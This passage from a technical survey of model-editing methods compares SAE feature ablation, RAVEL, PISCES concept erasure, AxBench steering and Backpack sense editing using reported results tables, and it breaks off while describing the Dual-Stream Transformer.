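The function σ sets weak readings to zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the original space. Training minimises the distance between h and h′ plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token. Training does not specify what the features mean, so researchers usually label them afterwards by having a language model summarise the texts in which each feature is active. They ablate a feature by setting its strength to zero before decoding, and amplify it by raising its strength.

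In the earlier example, a and b had a cosine of 0.6 and the text contained only the second feature, so projecting out a removed 36% of that feature. An SAE can avoid this loss if its encoder measures the activation along a and b and sets any value below 0.7 to zero. The values are 0.6 and 1, so only the second feature is active, and ablating the first correctly changes nothing.

The same SAE reconstructs the activation badly when both features are present at strength 1. Each reading is then 1.6, as before, and the decoder returns 1.6(a + b) instead of a + b. Ablating the first feature leaves 1.6b, so the second is 60% too strong. Real SAEs can learn different directions for reading and writing a feature, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

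The difference between h and h′ is the reconstruction error. If a researcher replaces h with the decoder's output, the model loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, even if the edit changes no feature. The researcher can avoid this damage by adding only the change in the decoder's output to h. But this method doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the feature's strength. In the example, it gives b − 0.6a, the same result as projection.

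### RAVEL

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs and other methods can isolate one attribute of an entity in Llama 2 7B. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The goal is to change one attribute in the model's activations without changing the others.

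Suppose a method identifies one part of the activation as encoding a city's country. To test this, researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy that part into a run about Paris, at the last token of the city's name. This is activation patching restricted to one part of a vector. The model's answer should change from "France" to "Japan" when the prompt asks for the country, but remain "French" or "Europe" when it asks for the language or the continent.

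The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the model gives the second city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the model still gives the first city's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. An edit that does nothing has an isolation score near 100% and a cause score near 0%, so it scores about 50% overall.

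Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns where to patch by trying to produce the right answers. It searches for k perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix W. For activations h from the Paris run and h′ from the Tokyo run, the edited activation is

(I − WᵀW)h + WᵀWh′

The first term removes the Paris run's values along the k directions, and the second inserts the Tokyo run's values. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts W to make "Japan" more likely after a prompt about the country. This objective doesn't penalize W for also capturing the language or continent, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also rewards keeping the model's original answers about the other attributes.

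The table gives scores in percent. The first two columns show averages over all five entity types, tested on new entities or new prompts. The last two show scores for changing the country of new cities.

| Method | Overall, new entities | Overall, new prompts | Country, cause | Country, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
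| Linear probe (RLAP) | 48.8 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| Selecting individual neurons (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

The SAE did no better overall than leaving the model alone. Its edits to the country often worked but changed other attributes more than half the time. Its edits to the language of new cities usually left other attributes intact, with an isolation score of 91.8%, but rarely changed the language, with a cause score of only 5.0%. The SAE had 16,384 features for a 4,096-dimensional activation, and a linear classifier chose which features to patch, so a larger SAE or a better choice of features might have scored higher. Huang and colleagues also note that reconstruction error makes an SAE less faithful to the model. The other methods rotate the activation or select parts of it, so they don't introduce this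 error.

MDAS isolated the country far better than DAS, but its edits took effect less often. It could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though it did separate language from continent. Changing Paris's country to Japan can therefore leave its continent as Europe, but will tend to change its language to Japanese. The isolation score is an average, so it can be high despite such a failure. For example, the score would be 82.7% if four attributes stayed the same 95% of the time and the language stayed the same only a third of the time.

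Whether such a change is damage depends on the purpose of the edit. If an edit to Paris's country also moves Paris to Asia, RAVEL counts the change of continent as an error, while a test of ripple effects in fact editing would count it as a success. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that Llama 2 itself computes one from the other or stores them together. Isolation also varied by layer, rising from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16 when MDAS was used to edit a city's country.

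Like SPLINCE, MDAS needs labelled examples for every attribute it protects. The isolation score covers only the attributes that MDAS trained on, with new cities or new wording, so it would not detect damage to other facts, such as a city's population.

### Editing groups of features

One reason an SAE edit can fail is that a concept often occupies many features across several layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers grouped features that rise and fall together, then edited each group as a unit. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and existing SAEs for its layers:

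1. They ran a prompt such as one asking for the capital of China and kept the five strongest features at each token in each layer.
2. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9.
3. They discarded features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these are too general to represent a particular country or word.
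4. They treated each connected group among the remaining features as a component and ablated it to see how the model's predictions changed.

Some components represented a concept, such as China, and others a relation, such as "capital of". To change the answer, the researchers ablated the component for the prompt's concept or relation and amplified one from another prompt. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component on a question about China's language, the model's top answer became "English". When they replaced China with Nigeria and the currency relation with "capital" on a question about China's currency, the model answered "Abuja".

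The tasks covered three facts about each of 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs. The unedited model answered all of them correctly. The first three rows below show how often the intended new answer appeared. The other rows show the model's accuracy after the researchers ablated components from the task named at the top. This accuracy excludes questions about the ablated concept and relation.

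| | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| New relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| New concept and relation | 90% | 64% | 19% |
| Accuracy on country facts after ablation | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Accuracy on translation after ablation | 93% | 83% | 64% |
| Accuracy on verbs after ablation | 100% | 100% | 63% |

On country facts, editing whole components, which are groups of features, succeeded 96%, 93% and 90% of the time, compared with 83%, 83% and 75% for editing only the most influential feature for each concept or relation.

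The results for verbs are much worse, both in making the intended change and in leaving everything else intact. Switching to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms and antonyms depend too much on context for a component that simply promotes certain tokens, and that attention heads may carry these relations. Switching to the first letter of a verb worked 81% of the time, or 79% when the verb changed as well. In one example where it failed, the prompt asked for the opposite of "break" and the edit was meant to produce the first letter of "like", but the model gave "like" a probability of 31% and "L" only 6.3%.

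Ablating the verb components lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%, so these components must contain features that other tasks need. Reconstruction error alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers replaced activations with the SAEs' output during every edit, and the model still scored perfectly on verbs after they ablated the country components.

This experiment's task is easier than RAVEL's. Replacing China with Nigeria is supposed to change the capital, currency and language together, so the edit has to separate the country from the question but doesn't have to separate the facts about a country from each other. The researchers also selected the components partly by hand. The feature labels were an unreliable guide, since none of the components from prompts about Spain contained a feature with "Spain" in its description. The answers were also too short to show much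 about fluency.

### Removing knowledge from the weights through features

FeatureErase and PISCES use SAE features to decide which stored weights to change, so their edits, unlike those above, are permanent.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tested FeatureErase on private information. They invented 1,500 facts, such as a person's social security number, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to learn them. They then found the SAE features most active on these facts. For each of these features, FeatureErase sets that feature to 1 and all others to 0, then multiplies by the transpose of the encoder matrix to find the MLP neurons most involved in it. It sets those neurons' output weights to zero. The comparison method deletes the output weights of neurons it links directly to the facts.

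| | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to answer private questions | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| The same, for reworded questions | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Correct answers to unrelated questions | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |

Editing features worked much better than deleting neurons on every measure, including perplexity, which changed about a third as much. The largest gain was on reworded questions, where deleting neurons left most of the private facts recoverable. But 35% to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were wrong after the feature edit, and the scores for the unedited models are missing, so it is unclear how many of those errors the edit caused. The final formula appears to delete whole columns of the weight matrix, although Chen and colleagues describe the edit as finer than that. If so, the improvement came from choosing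 better columns, not from editing smaller parts of them.

PISCES makes a finer change. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, begin with the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the rows of its second weight matrix. An SAE trained on the outputs can therefore split each row into features as well. PISCES edits the rows in three steps:

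1. It multiplies each feature's direction by the matrix that produces the model's logits, which shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It keeps features whose top or bottom tokens mostly concern the concept, and a researcher checks the list.
2. It finds the rows in which one of these features is strong. If the feature's largest strength in any row is 10 and the threshold is half of that, a row with strength 6 qualifies and a row with strength 4 doesn't.
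3. It gives the feature a negative strength in each row that qualifies, such as −10, decodes the result and stores it in place of the original row.

One purpose of the threshold is to limit reconstruction error. Every decoded row differs slightly from the original, even where PISCES changed no feature, and these differences accumulate over thousands of rows. The model's MMLU score also tended to be lower after edits to concepts for which PISCES selected more features, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 11 concepts. The researchers suspect that accumulated reconstruction error is the cause.

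Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with the fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit and with two fine-tuning methods for removing knowledge, RMU and ELM. For each concept, they tried 100 settings of each method and chose the one that did best on separate validation questions. The concepts included Harry Potter, guns and uranium. In the table, 100% is the unedited model's score. "Related subjects" are close to the concept, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. "Instructions" is a language model's rating of how well the edited model carries out everyday requests. The last column measures knowledge of the concept after further fine-tuning on texts about it that do not contain the answers.

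| Model | Method | Concept (lower is better) | Related subjects | MMLU | Instructions | Concept after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 57.0% | 76.1% | 79.5% |
| | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 99.4% | 79.4% |
| | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
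| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 100.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 102.3% |
| | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 103.1% |
| | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 93.2% |
| | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.4% |

PISCES clearly beat the fact editors, which have to overwrite a concept one statement at a time. Its advantage over the best fine-tuning method is smaller. On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU are within statistical error in every column except the last. All the leading methods look nearly harmless on MMLU, but even PISCES loses 12% to 16% on questions about related subjects.

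The relearning test shows the most important difference. Retraining on texts without the answers raised Llama's knowledge of the concepts from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level. Much of the knowledge must therefore have survived the edit, perhaps in attention heads, which PISCES doesn't change, or in features the SAE didn't capture.

The outcome also depends on how well the features match the concept. PISCES worked best for golf, baseball and Ireland, which had clear features of their own, and less well for uranium, which didn't. The more closely the features matched a concept, the less knowledge of it tended to remain after editing (correlation −0.72).

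*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared methods on eight concepts and found a similar balance between PISCES and fine-tuning. On open questions, PISCES left an accuracy of 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% for RMU. CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress chosen SAE features, left 2.5% and 5.5%. These are raw accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages above. The researchers had also tuned every method on multiple-choice questions, which may put PISCES at a disadvantage because it is meant to stop a model from generating information about a concept.

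### AxBench and the choice of features

SAEs have done worse at adding a concept than at removing one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested adding 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an unrelated request. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

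A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of small added matrices | 0.615 | – |
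| ReFT-r1, a learned direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model for the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE feature. The difference of means won 58.7% of direct comparisons with SAEs, counting each tie as half a win, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than it appears from the averages. Some other simple methods, including the linear probe, were worse than SAEs at steering.

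The choice of feature is a more likely cause of the poor steering scores than reconstruction error. Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction to the original activation and never replaced that activation with the decoder's output, so reconstruction error can't explain the scores. The concepts came from automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels account for part of the SAEs' low scores. Using labelled texts to choose features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A feature that is active when a concept appears may have little influence on whether the model writes about that concept. PISCES partly avoids this problem by selecting features for the tokens they promote.

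*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives further evidence that feature selection matters. When features were selected and labelled with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. This answers much of the original criticism, though LoRA was well behind prompting, and the procedure needs labelled examples, which SAEs are attractive partly for avoiding. The paper also reports evidence that steering may not require very sparse features. That would matter for collateral damage, because SAEs that use more features at once usually reconstruct activations more accurately.

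## Editing word senses in Backpack language models

A Backpack is itself a language model, unlike a sparse autoencoder. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues introduced it in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). It gives every word in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A researcher can change one of these vectors and calculate beforehand how the change will affect a prediction.

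### How a Backpack predicts the next word

Each word x has k sense vectors, C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ, which are the same in every text. The main models use k = 16. A transformer reads the text so far, but it produces only weights, which determine how much each sense of each word contributes to the next prediction. The output at position i is

o_i = Σ_ℓ Σ_j α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

logits_i = E o_i

Here ℓ runs over the senses, j runs over the words up to position i, and the matrix E turns the output vector into one logit per vocabulary word. The weights α are never negative, and for each sense they add up to 1 across the text.

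Training rewards sense vectors only for helping to predict the next word, so they don't correspond to dictionary senses. For "science", one vector promotes "fiction" and "literacy", another promotes "replication" and "citation", and a third promotes "settled". Senses with the same number tend to have similar roles for many words. Sense 12 promotes related words, such as "fast" for "quickly", and sense 3 promotes likely continuations, such as "cutter" for "pizza".

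A Backpack separates information only in this final sum. The transformer that computes the sum's weights is as entangled as any other, whereas the dual-stream design divides the residual stream itself.

### What removing a sense changes

Removing sense ℓ of the word at position j subtracts this from the logits:

α_ℓij E C(x_j)_ℓ

Editing a sense vector leaves the other terms in the sum unchanged because the transformer computes the weights without using the sense vectors. No layer comes after the sum to compensate for the edit, so the self-repair that complicates ablations in ordinary transformers can't happen within a single prediction. When the model writes a longer text, though, a word changed by the edit becomes part of the input and affects all later weights.

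Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, compared the calculated and actual effects of removing the ten largest contributions, one at a time, at each of 300 positions. The two agreed to about one part in a million. When the researchers added a small nonlinear network after the contributions were summed, the calculation was typically off by nearly half.

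Each sense vector can be removed separately, with calculable effects, but the removal can still do damage because one vector can combine several kinds of information. In the 2023 model, sense 10 of "nurse" gives "She" a score of 11.62 and "His" a score of −13.24. If the sense has a weight of 0.1 in a sentence, removing it lowers the logit of "She" by 1.16 and raises that of "His" by 1.32, so the odds of "She" over "His" fall by a factor of 12. But the same sense gives "professional" a score of 12.21, so that word's logit also falls, by 1.22. Sense 10 of "developer" suppresses "corruption" and "HR" along with "She".

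Hewitt and colleagues reduced gender bias by editing sense 10 of profession words. They measured the bias by giving the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. Removing sense 10 from the profession word lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and scaling the sense by a separately fitted factor for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, projecting the difference between "he" and "she" out of the profession's input embedding lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

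The baseline was weak because it changed one direction at the model's input, whereas LEACE could have been applied to the hidden states of every layer. The experiment's only check for collateral damage was a plot of how the most likely next words changed for one prompt.

### From Apple to HP

For a proof of concept in fact editing, Hewitt and colleagues made the model associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple. Let c be a sense vector of "MacBook", and let r and a be the embeddings of "Apple" and "HP", meaning their rows in E. The edit removes the part of c that points along r and adds a matching amount of a:

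c′ = c + (c·r / ‖r‖²)(a/φ − r), where φ = ‖a‖² / ‖r‖²

(The paper's formula divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple", but the projection it describes requires dividing by the squared length of the embedding.) Senses that don't promote "Apple" have c·r = 0, so the edit doesn't change them.

To see what happens to other words, suppose all embeddings have length 1 and one sense of "MacBook" gives "Apple" a score of 10.

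| Word | Cosine with "Apple" | Cosine with "HP" | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0.3 | −7 |
| HP | 0.3 | 1 | +7 |
| iPhone | 0.5 | 0.2 | −3 |
| orchard | 0.2 | 0 | −2 |

The lower score for "iPhone" may be welcome, but the change for "orchard" is an unwanted side effect. The output embeddings of about 50,000 words share 768 dimensions, so they must overlap. A Backpack does not remove this source of entanglement, but it lets the editor list every affected word in advance.

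The edit also leaves every prediction exactly the same in any text that doesn't contain "MacBook". ROME and MEMIT can't guarantee this, because they change weights used to process every text. But the edit doesn't change the senses of "Apple", so a prompt about Apple's laptops that doesn't name the MacBook can still lead the model to predict "MacBook". ROME's edits are also one-way, changing what the model predicts about a subject but not whether other prompts lead to that subject.

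After the edit, the model continued a sentence about the MacBook's form factor with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". The paper gives only a few such samples, and it doesn't report a success rate or test unrelated facts about the MacBook.

### Sense finetuning

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these handmade edits with an automatic method and tested it much more thoroughly. The method receives one simple example of each desired behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The test uses more natural text, such as a paragraph about Mauritius in which the model eventually has to supply the capital's name.

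The experiment also limits how much an edit may harm the model in general. On ordinary web text, the edited model's average loss must satisfy

loss after the edit / loss before the edit ≤ 1 + ε

with ε set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. These limits are very strict. For a model with a loss of 3 nats, about that of the 2023 Backpack, the smallest ε allows a rise of 0.00003 nats.

Sense finetuning works in two steps:

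1. It scores each sense vector by its total weight in the example, minus a multiple of its average weight in ordinary text. It keeps the 5 to 12 highest-scoring vectors for each example, out of about 800,000.
2. It adjusts these vectors by gradient descent and freezes the rest of the model. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the predictions for ordinary text close to the originals.

The gradient mostly moves a chosen sense towards the embedding of the desired next word. For "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method selected senses of "aur", a token in "Nauru", and raised their scores for the two tokens of "Yaren". Any other word containing the token "aur" uses the same senses, so the edit can affect it too.

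The researchers compared editing word senses with fine-tuning all the weights and with LoRA on six tasks: capitals, chief executives, stereotypes about groups, pronouns for professions, verb agreement, and recently prominent people and things. Each task has its own threshold for success. For capitals, the model must give the right answer a probability of at least 20%. For professions, the probabilities of "he" and "she" must be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

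Sense finetuning can also be used to adjust the predictions of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and no sense vectors. A Backpack with 170 million parameters is finetuned, and the resulting change in its log-probabilities is added to the log-probabilities of the unedited GPT-J. The table shows the average gain in success rate, in percentage points.

| Allowed rise in loss | Backpack, all weights | Backpack, LoRA | Backpack, senses | GPT-J, all weights | GPT-J, LoRA | GPT-J plus edited Backpack |
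|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Within the Backpack, editing senses was the best method at every limit, and its lead was largest at strict limits. Pronouns and verb agreement account for most of that lead. At the strictest limit, they improved by 12.0 and 10.6 points, while capitals improved by 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 for fine-tuning all the weights. So the method was much better at changing a general pattern associated with a word than at adding a fact.

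### How strong is the comparison with an entangled network?

The GPT-J columns are the best evidence that a separated network is easier to edit than an entangled one. On average, combining GPT-J with the Backpack beat editing GPT-J directly only at the strictest limit, by 4.1 points to 1.0. At looser limits, direct editing worked better.

Two details of the setup may have worsened GPT-J's results. Hewitt and colleagues found that all the methods needed carefully chosen learning rates to stay within the limits, but they tried 25 settings for each Backpack method and only 10 for each GPT-J method. They also trained GPT-J with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, and the Backpack with 32-bit numbers. The useful changes are tiny under the strictest limit, so rounding may have erased some of GPT-J's.

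A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers didn't apply a specialised fact editor to GPT-J. They did test one, MEMIT, on Pythia 6.9B, an ordinary transformer of similar size, with the 0.01% limit. When MEMIT received only the example text, as the other methods did, it raised success by 2.7 points on capitals and 7.3 on pronouns. When the researchers also marked which words named the subject, the gains were 21.0 and 32.2 points. At the same limit, GPT-J combined with the edited Backpack gained 6.4 points on capitals and 5.0 on pronouns. The models started from different success rates, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a good editor with the right information can change an entangled network substantially under a tight limit. Even with the subject marked, MEMIT did poorly on stereotypes and verb agreement, where sense finetuning seems to have a real advantage.

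The limit on general loss also did not prevent all of the damage. For each task, the researchers wrote a set of texts where the edit should not apply, such as a passage about temples in Japan that calls for "Kyoto" and not the capital. With the 0.1% limit, sense finetuning raised the loss on dictionary definitions of the stereotyped groups from 51.9 to 59.1, an increase of 14%. (These losses are totals for a whole passage, not averages per token.) LoRA raised it by 2.1 and full fine-tuning by 0.1, though both had done much less to reduce the stereotypes. At the strictest limit, sense finetuning did close to zero damage on all six sets.

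The pronoun texts test whether a model can still use gender when the context specifies it. They introduce a nurse with "her", and the model should later continue with "she". Sense finetuning did not measurably weaken this ability at any limit. The model can infer the right pronoun from the senses of "her", which the edit to "nurse" doesn't change. In the Pythia models, LoRA and full fine-tuning noticeably weakened the ability to continue with the right pronoun.

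### Weights that can be negative

In the original Backpack, context can ignore a sense but can't count it against a word. Skianis and colleagues removed this restriction in the differential Backpack. It computes two sets of weights for each sense and subtracts one from the other:

A_ℓ = softmax(first scores) − λ_ℓ softmax(second scores)

The model learns the factor λ_ℓ, which averaged about 0.85 in the main models. The prediction is still linear in the sense vectors, so the effect of removing one can still be calculated exactly.

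The new model gave a river-related sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50 in a sentence about finance and −0.10 in a sentence about a river. In the original design, the weight of the corresponding sense hardly changed (0.06 and 0.07). But suppressing a word's wrong meaning isn't the main use of negative weights. Setting them all to zero in the trained model raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, and the damage was slightly smaller after words with many meanings than after words with one. The new design also showed no reliable advantage on a standard test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

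### The debiasing test

Skianis and colleagues then tested whether signed weights make edits more selective. For each of 20 profession nouns, they found the sense with the largest difference between its scores for "he" and "she". They compared three edits to that sense's weights: halving them, setting them to zero, and making them all negative, so that the sense lowers the scores of words it used to raise.

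Bias here is the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" over six sentence templates. A bias of 1.16 corresponds to one pronoun being about 3.2 times as likely as the other. Collateral damage is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, after removing gendered words and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1. The table gives the bias, with the KL divergence in brackets.

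| Parameters | Design | No edit | Sense removed | Sense made negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Original | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| | Differential | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| 170 million | Original | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| | Differential | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| 350 million | Original | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| | Differential | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

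At 170 million parameters, making the sense negative cut bias by 39.7% in the differential Backpack and by 31.4% in the original design. The KL divergence was 0.056 in the differential Backpack and 0.173 in the original, which the paper presents as less than a third of the damage.

This comparison overstates the new design's advantage, because making the sense negative is a poor edit for the original model, which was trained without negative weights. Compared with removing the sense, this edit more than triples the damage and lowers bias only from 1.20 to 1.19. Removal leaves the original model with a bias of 1.20 at a divergence of 0.052, almost the same as the differential model's 1.16 at 0.056. At 350 million parameters, removing the sense from the original model gives lower bias and slightly less damage (0.96 at 0.037) than the best edit to the differential model (1.01 at 0.042).

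The differential models reduce bias by more mainly because they start with more of it. Skianis and colleagues acknowledge this and claim better control, not a lower final bias. That advantage reverses at 70 million parameters, where making the sense negative lowered bias by 25% in the original model and by 17% in the differential one, and did three times as much damage to the differential model. The researchers can't explain the reversal. They trained only one model of each kind at each size for this test, so differences between training runs might account for some of the pattern.

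Perplexity on ordinary text changed by less than 0.004 in every case, but this is weak evidence about the effects of the edits, because they changed only 20 nouns and most sentences contain none of them. The test also has no equivalent of the nurse introduced with "her", so it doesn't show whether the edited models still use gender correctly when the text supplies it. The researchers edited only Backpacks, so the results compare two separated designs but don't show whether either is easier to edit than an ordinary transformer.

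### What the separation costs

Separated designs usually predict text less accurately than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Researchers call this drop in accuracy the interpretability tax, and Skianis and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Parameters | Transformer layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.1 million | 14 | 21.09 |
| Ordinary transformer, shallower | 51 million | 8 | 23.38 |
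| Original Backpack | 69.6 million | 8 | 24.60 |
| Differential Backpack | 69.6 million | 8 | 23.52 |

The differential Backpack's tax is 2.43 points of perplexity, or about 0.11 nats of loss, compared with 3.51 points for the original. To find the cause, the researchers added a small nonlinear network after the weighted sum, which meant that each sense's effect could no longer be calculated exactly. This lowered perplexity by only 0.43 points, so they attribute 18% of the tax to the requirement that predictions be linear in the senses.

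They attribute the rest to depth. The sense vectors take up parameters that the ordinary transformer uses for six more layers, and a transformer with the Backpack's eight layers does only 0.14 points better than the differential Backpack. The 18% figure depends on what one particular nonlinear network could add, and a different network might have added more. Still, the comparison with the eight-layer transformer supports their account. It also means that the Backpack's 19 million extra parameters did not improve prediction and only made the model easier to inspect and edit.

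The 2023 results fit this explanation. Hewitt and colleagues kept the transformer at 124 million parameters and added 46 million for the senses, and the Backpack matched the plain transformer's perplexity (20.1 and 20.2). But it took about 1.4 times as long to run and scored 76.3% on a test of English grammar, compared with 81.9% for the transformer. Perplexity alone therefore understates the Backpack's disadvantages. At 350 million parameters, the largest size in the 2026 study, the differential Backpack's tax was still 1.94 points. Nobody in these studies trained a Backpack with billions of parameters.

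### Adding senses to an existing model

Training a large Backpack from scratch would be expensive, so converting an existing model would help. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried this with SmolLM2-360M, a small English model, replacing its final hidden state with a weighted sum of 32 senses per token. Perplexity rose from 25.1 to 357 when they simply continued training, and to 196 when they trained the converted model to imitate the original. When they froze the original weights and trained only the new parts, perplexity was 237 with 32 senses and 826 with 8. Accuracy at recalling facts fell from 32% to between 4% and 12%.

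Cruz and Aji blame the small number of sense vectors per word. They collected 10,000 final hidden states from the original model and found that the 32 main directions captured 84.9% of the variance, while capturing 95% took 287 directions. They note that this doesn't prove conversion impossible, because different words supply different sense vectors. The sum also draws on every earlier word, so it can combine far more than 32 vectors. And Backpacks trained from scratch work with only 16 senses. Forcing a model into a form it did not learn is probably also part of the problem. Skianis and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they read sense vectors directly out of a trained transformer's attention heads, as these vectors left most of the model's output unexplained.

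Cruz and Aji therefore built ACROS, which keeps the original model and adds a sense path beside it:

H = B + gM

logits = WH

B is the frozen model's final hidden state, M is a weighted sum of sense vectors as in a Backpack, and W is the original output matrix. The factor g starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and training adjusts only g and the parts that produce M. This preserved the model's quality, with a perplexity of 25.09.

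It also loses most of what makes a Backpack useful for removing information. All the original knowledge remains in B, so deleting a sense from M can't delete a concept from the model. The sense path also contributes only about 1.7% as much as the original state, by the paper's measure.

To test edits, Cruz and Aji asked the model for a substitute for a word in context, such as "story" for "article", in 5,161 cases. They strengthened one sense of the word by 20% and measured the change in the log-probability of the substitutes human annotators had suggested. For comparison, they changed one coordinate of the ordinary hidden state by a similar amount. They used the annotators' answers to choose both the best sense and the best coordinate.

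| Edit | Rise in log-probability of substitutes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One sense | 0.00164 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One hidden coordinate | 0.01024 | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ |

The coordinate edit had 6.2 times the effect of the sense edit and 31 times the KL divergence, which Cruz and Aji take as evidence that sense edits are more surgical. But this comparison doesn't account for the edits' different strengths. For very small edits, the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, while the divergence grows with its square. If the coordinate edit were 6.2 times smaller, its effect would equal that of the sense edit, and its divergence would fall by a factor of about 39, to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly less than the sense edit's. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that editing a sense does less damage for the same effect, although senses are easier for a person to interpret than numbered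 coordinates.

Cruz and Aji also added senses to a larger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, where the effect of the best sense edit fell by nearly half, to 0.00089. They suspect that a better language model leaves less for the sense path to learn during training, so the path has less influence on the predictions.

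## Switching off one stream in a two-stream transformer

The Dual-Stream Transformer splits the residual stream itself in two, unlike a Backpack. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained small models of this kind and deleted one stream at a time to see how much each contributes.

### Two vectors at every position

The model keeps two vectors of equal length at each token position, a token stream t and a context stream c. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the feed-forward layers (the MLPs) add to it. Leaving out the rescaling, layer ℓ computes

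t(ℓ+1) = t(ℓ) + Attn(t(ℓ) + c(ℓ), t(ℓ))

c(ℓ+1) = c(ℓ) + FFN(t(ℓ+1) + c(ℓ))

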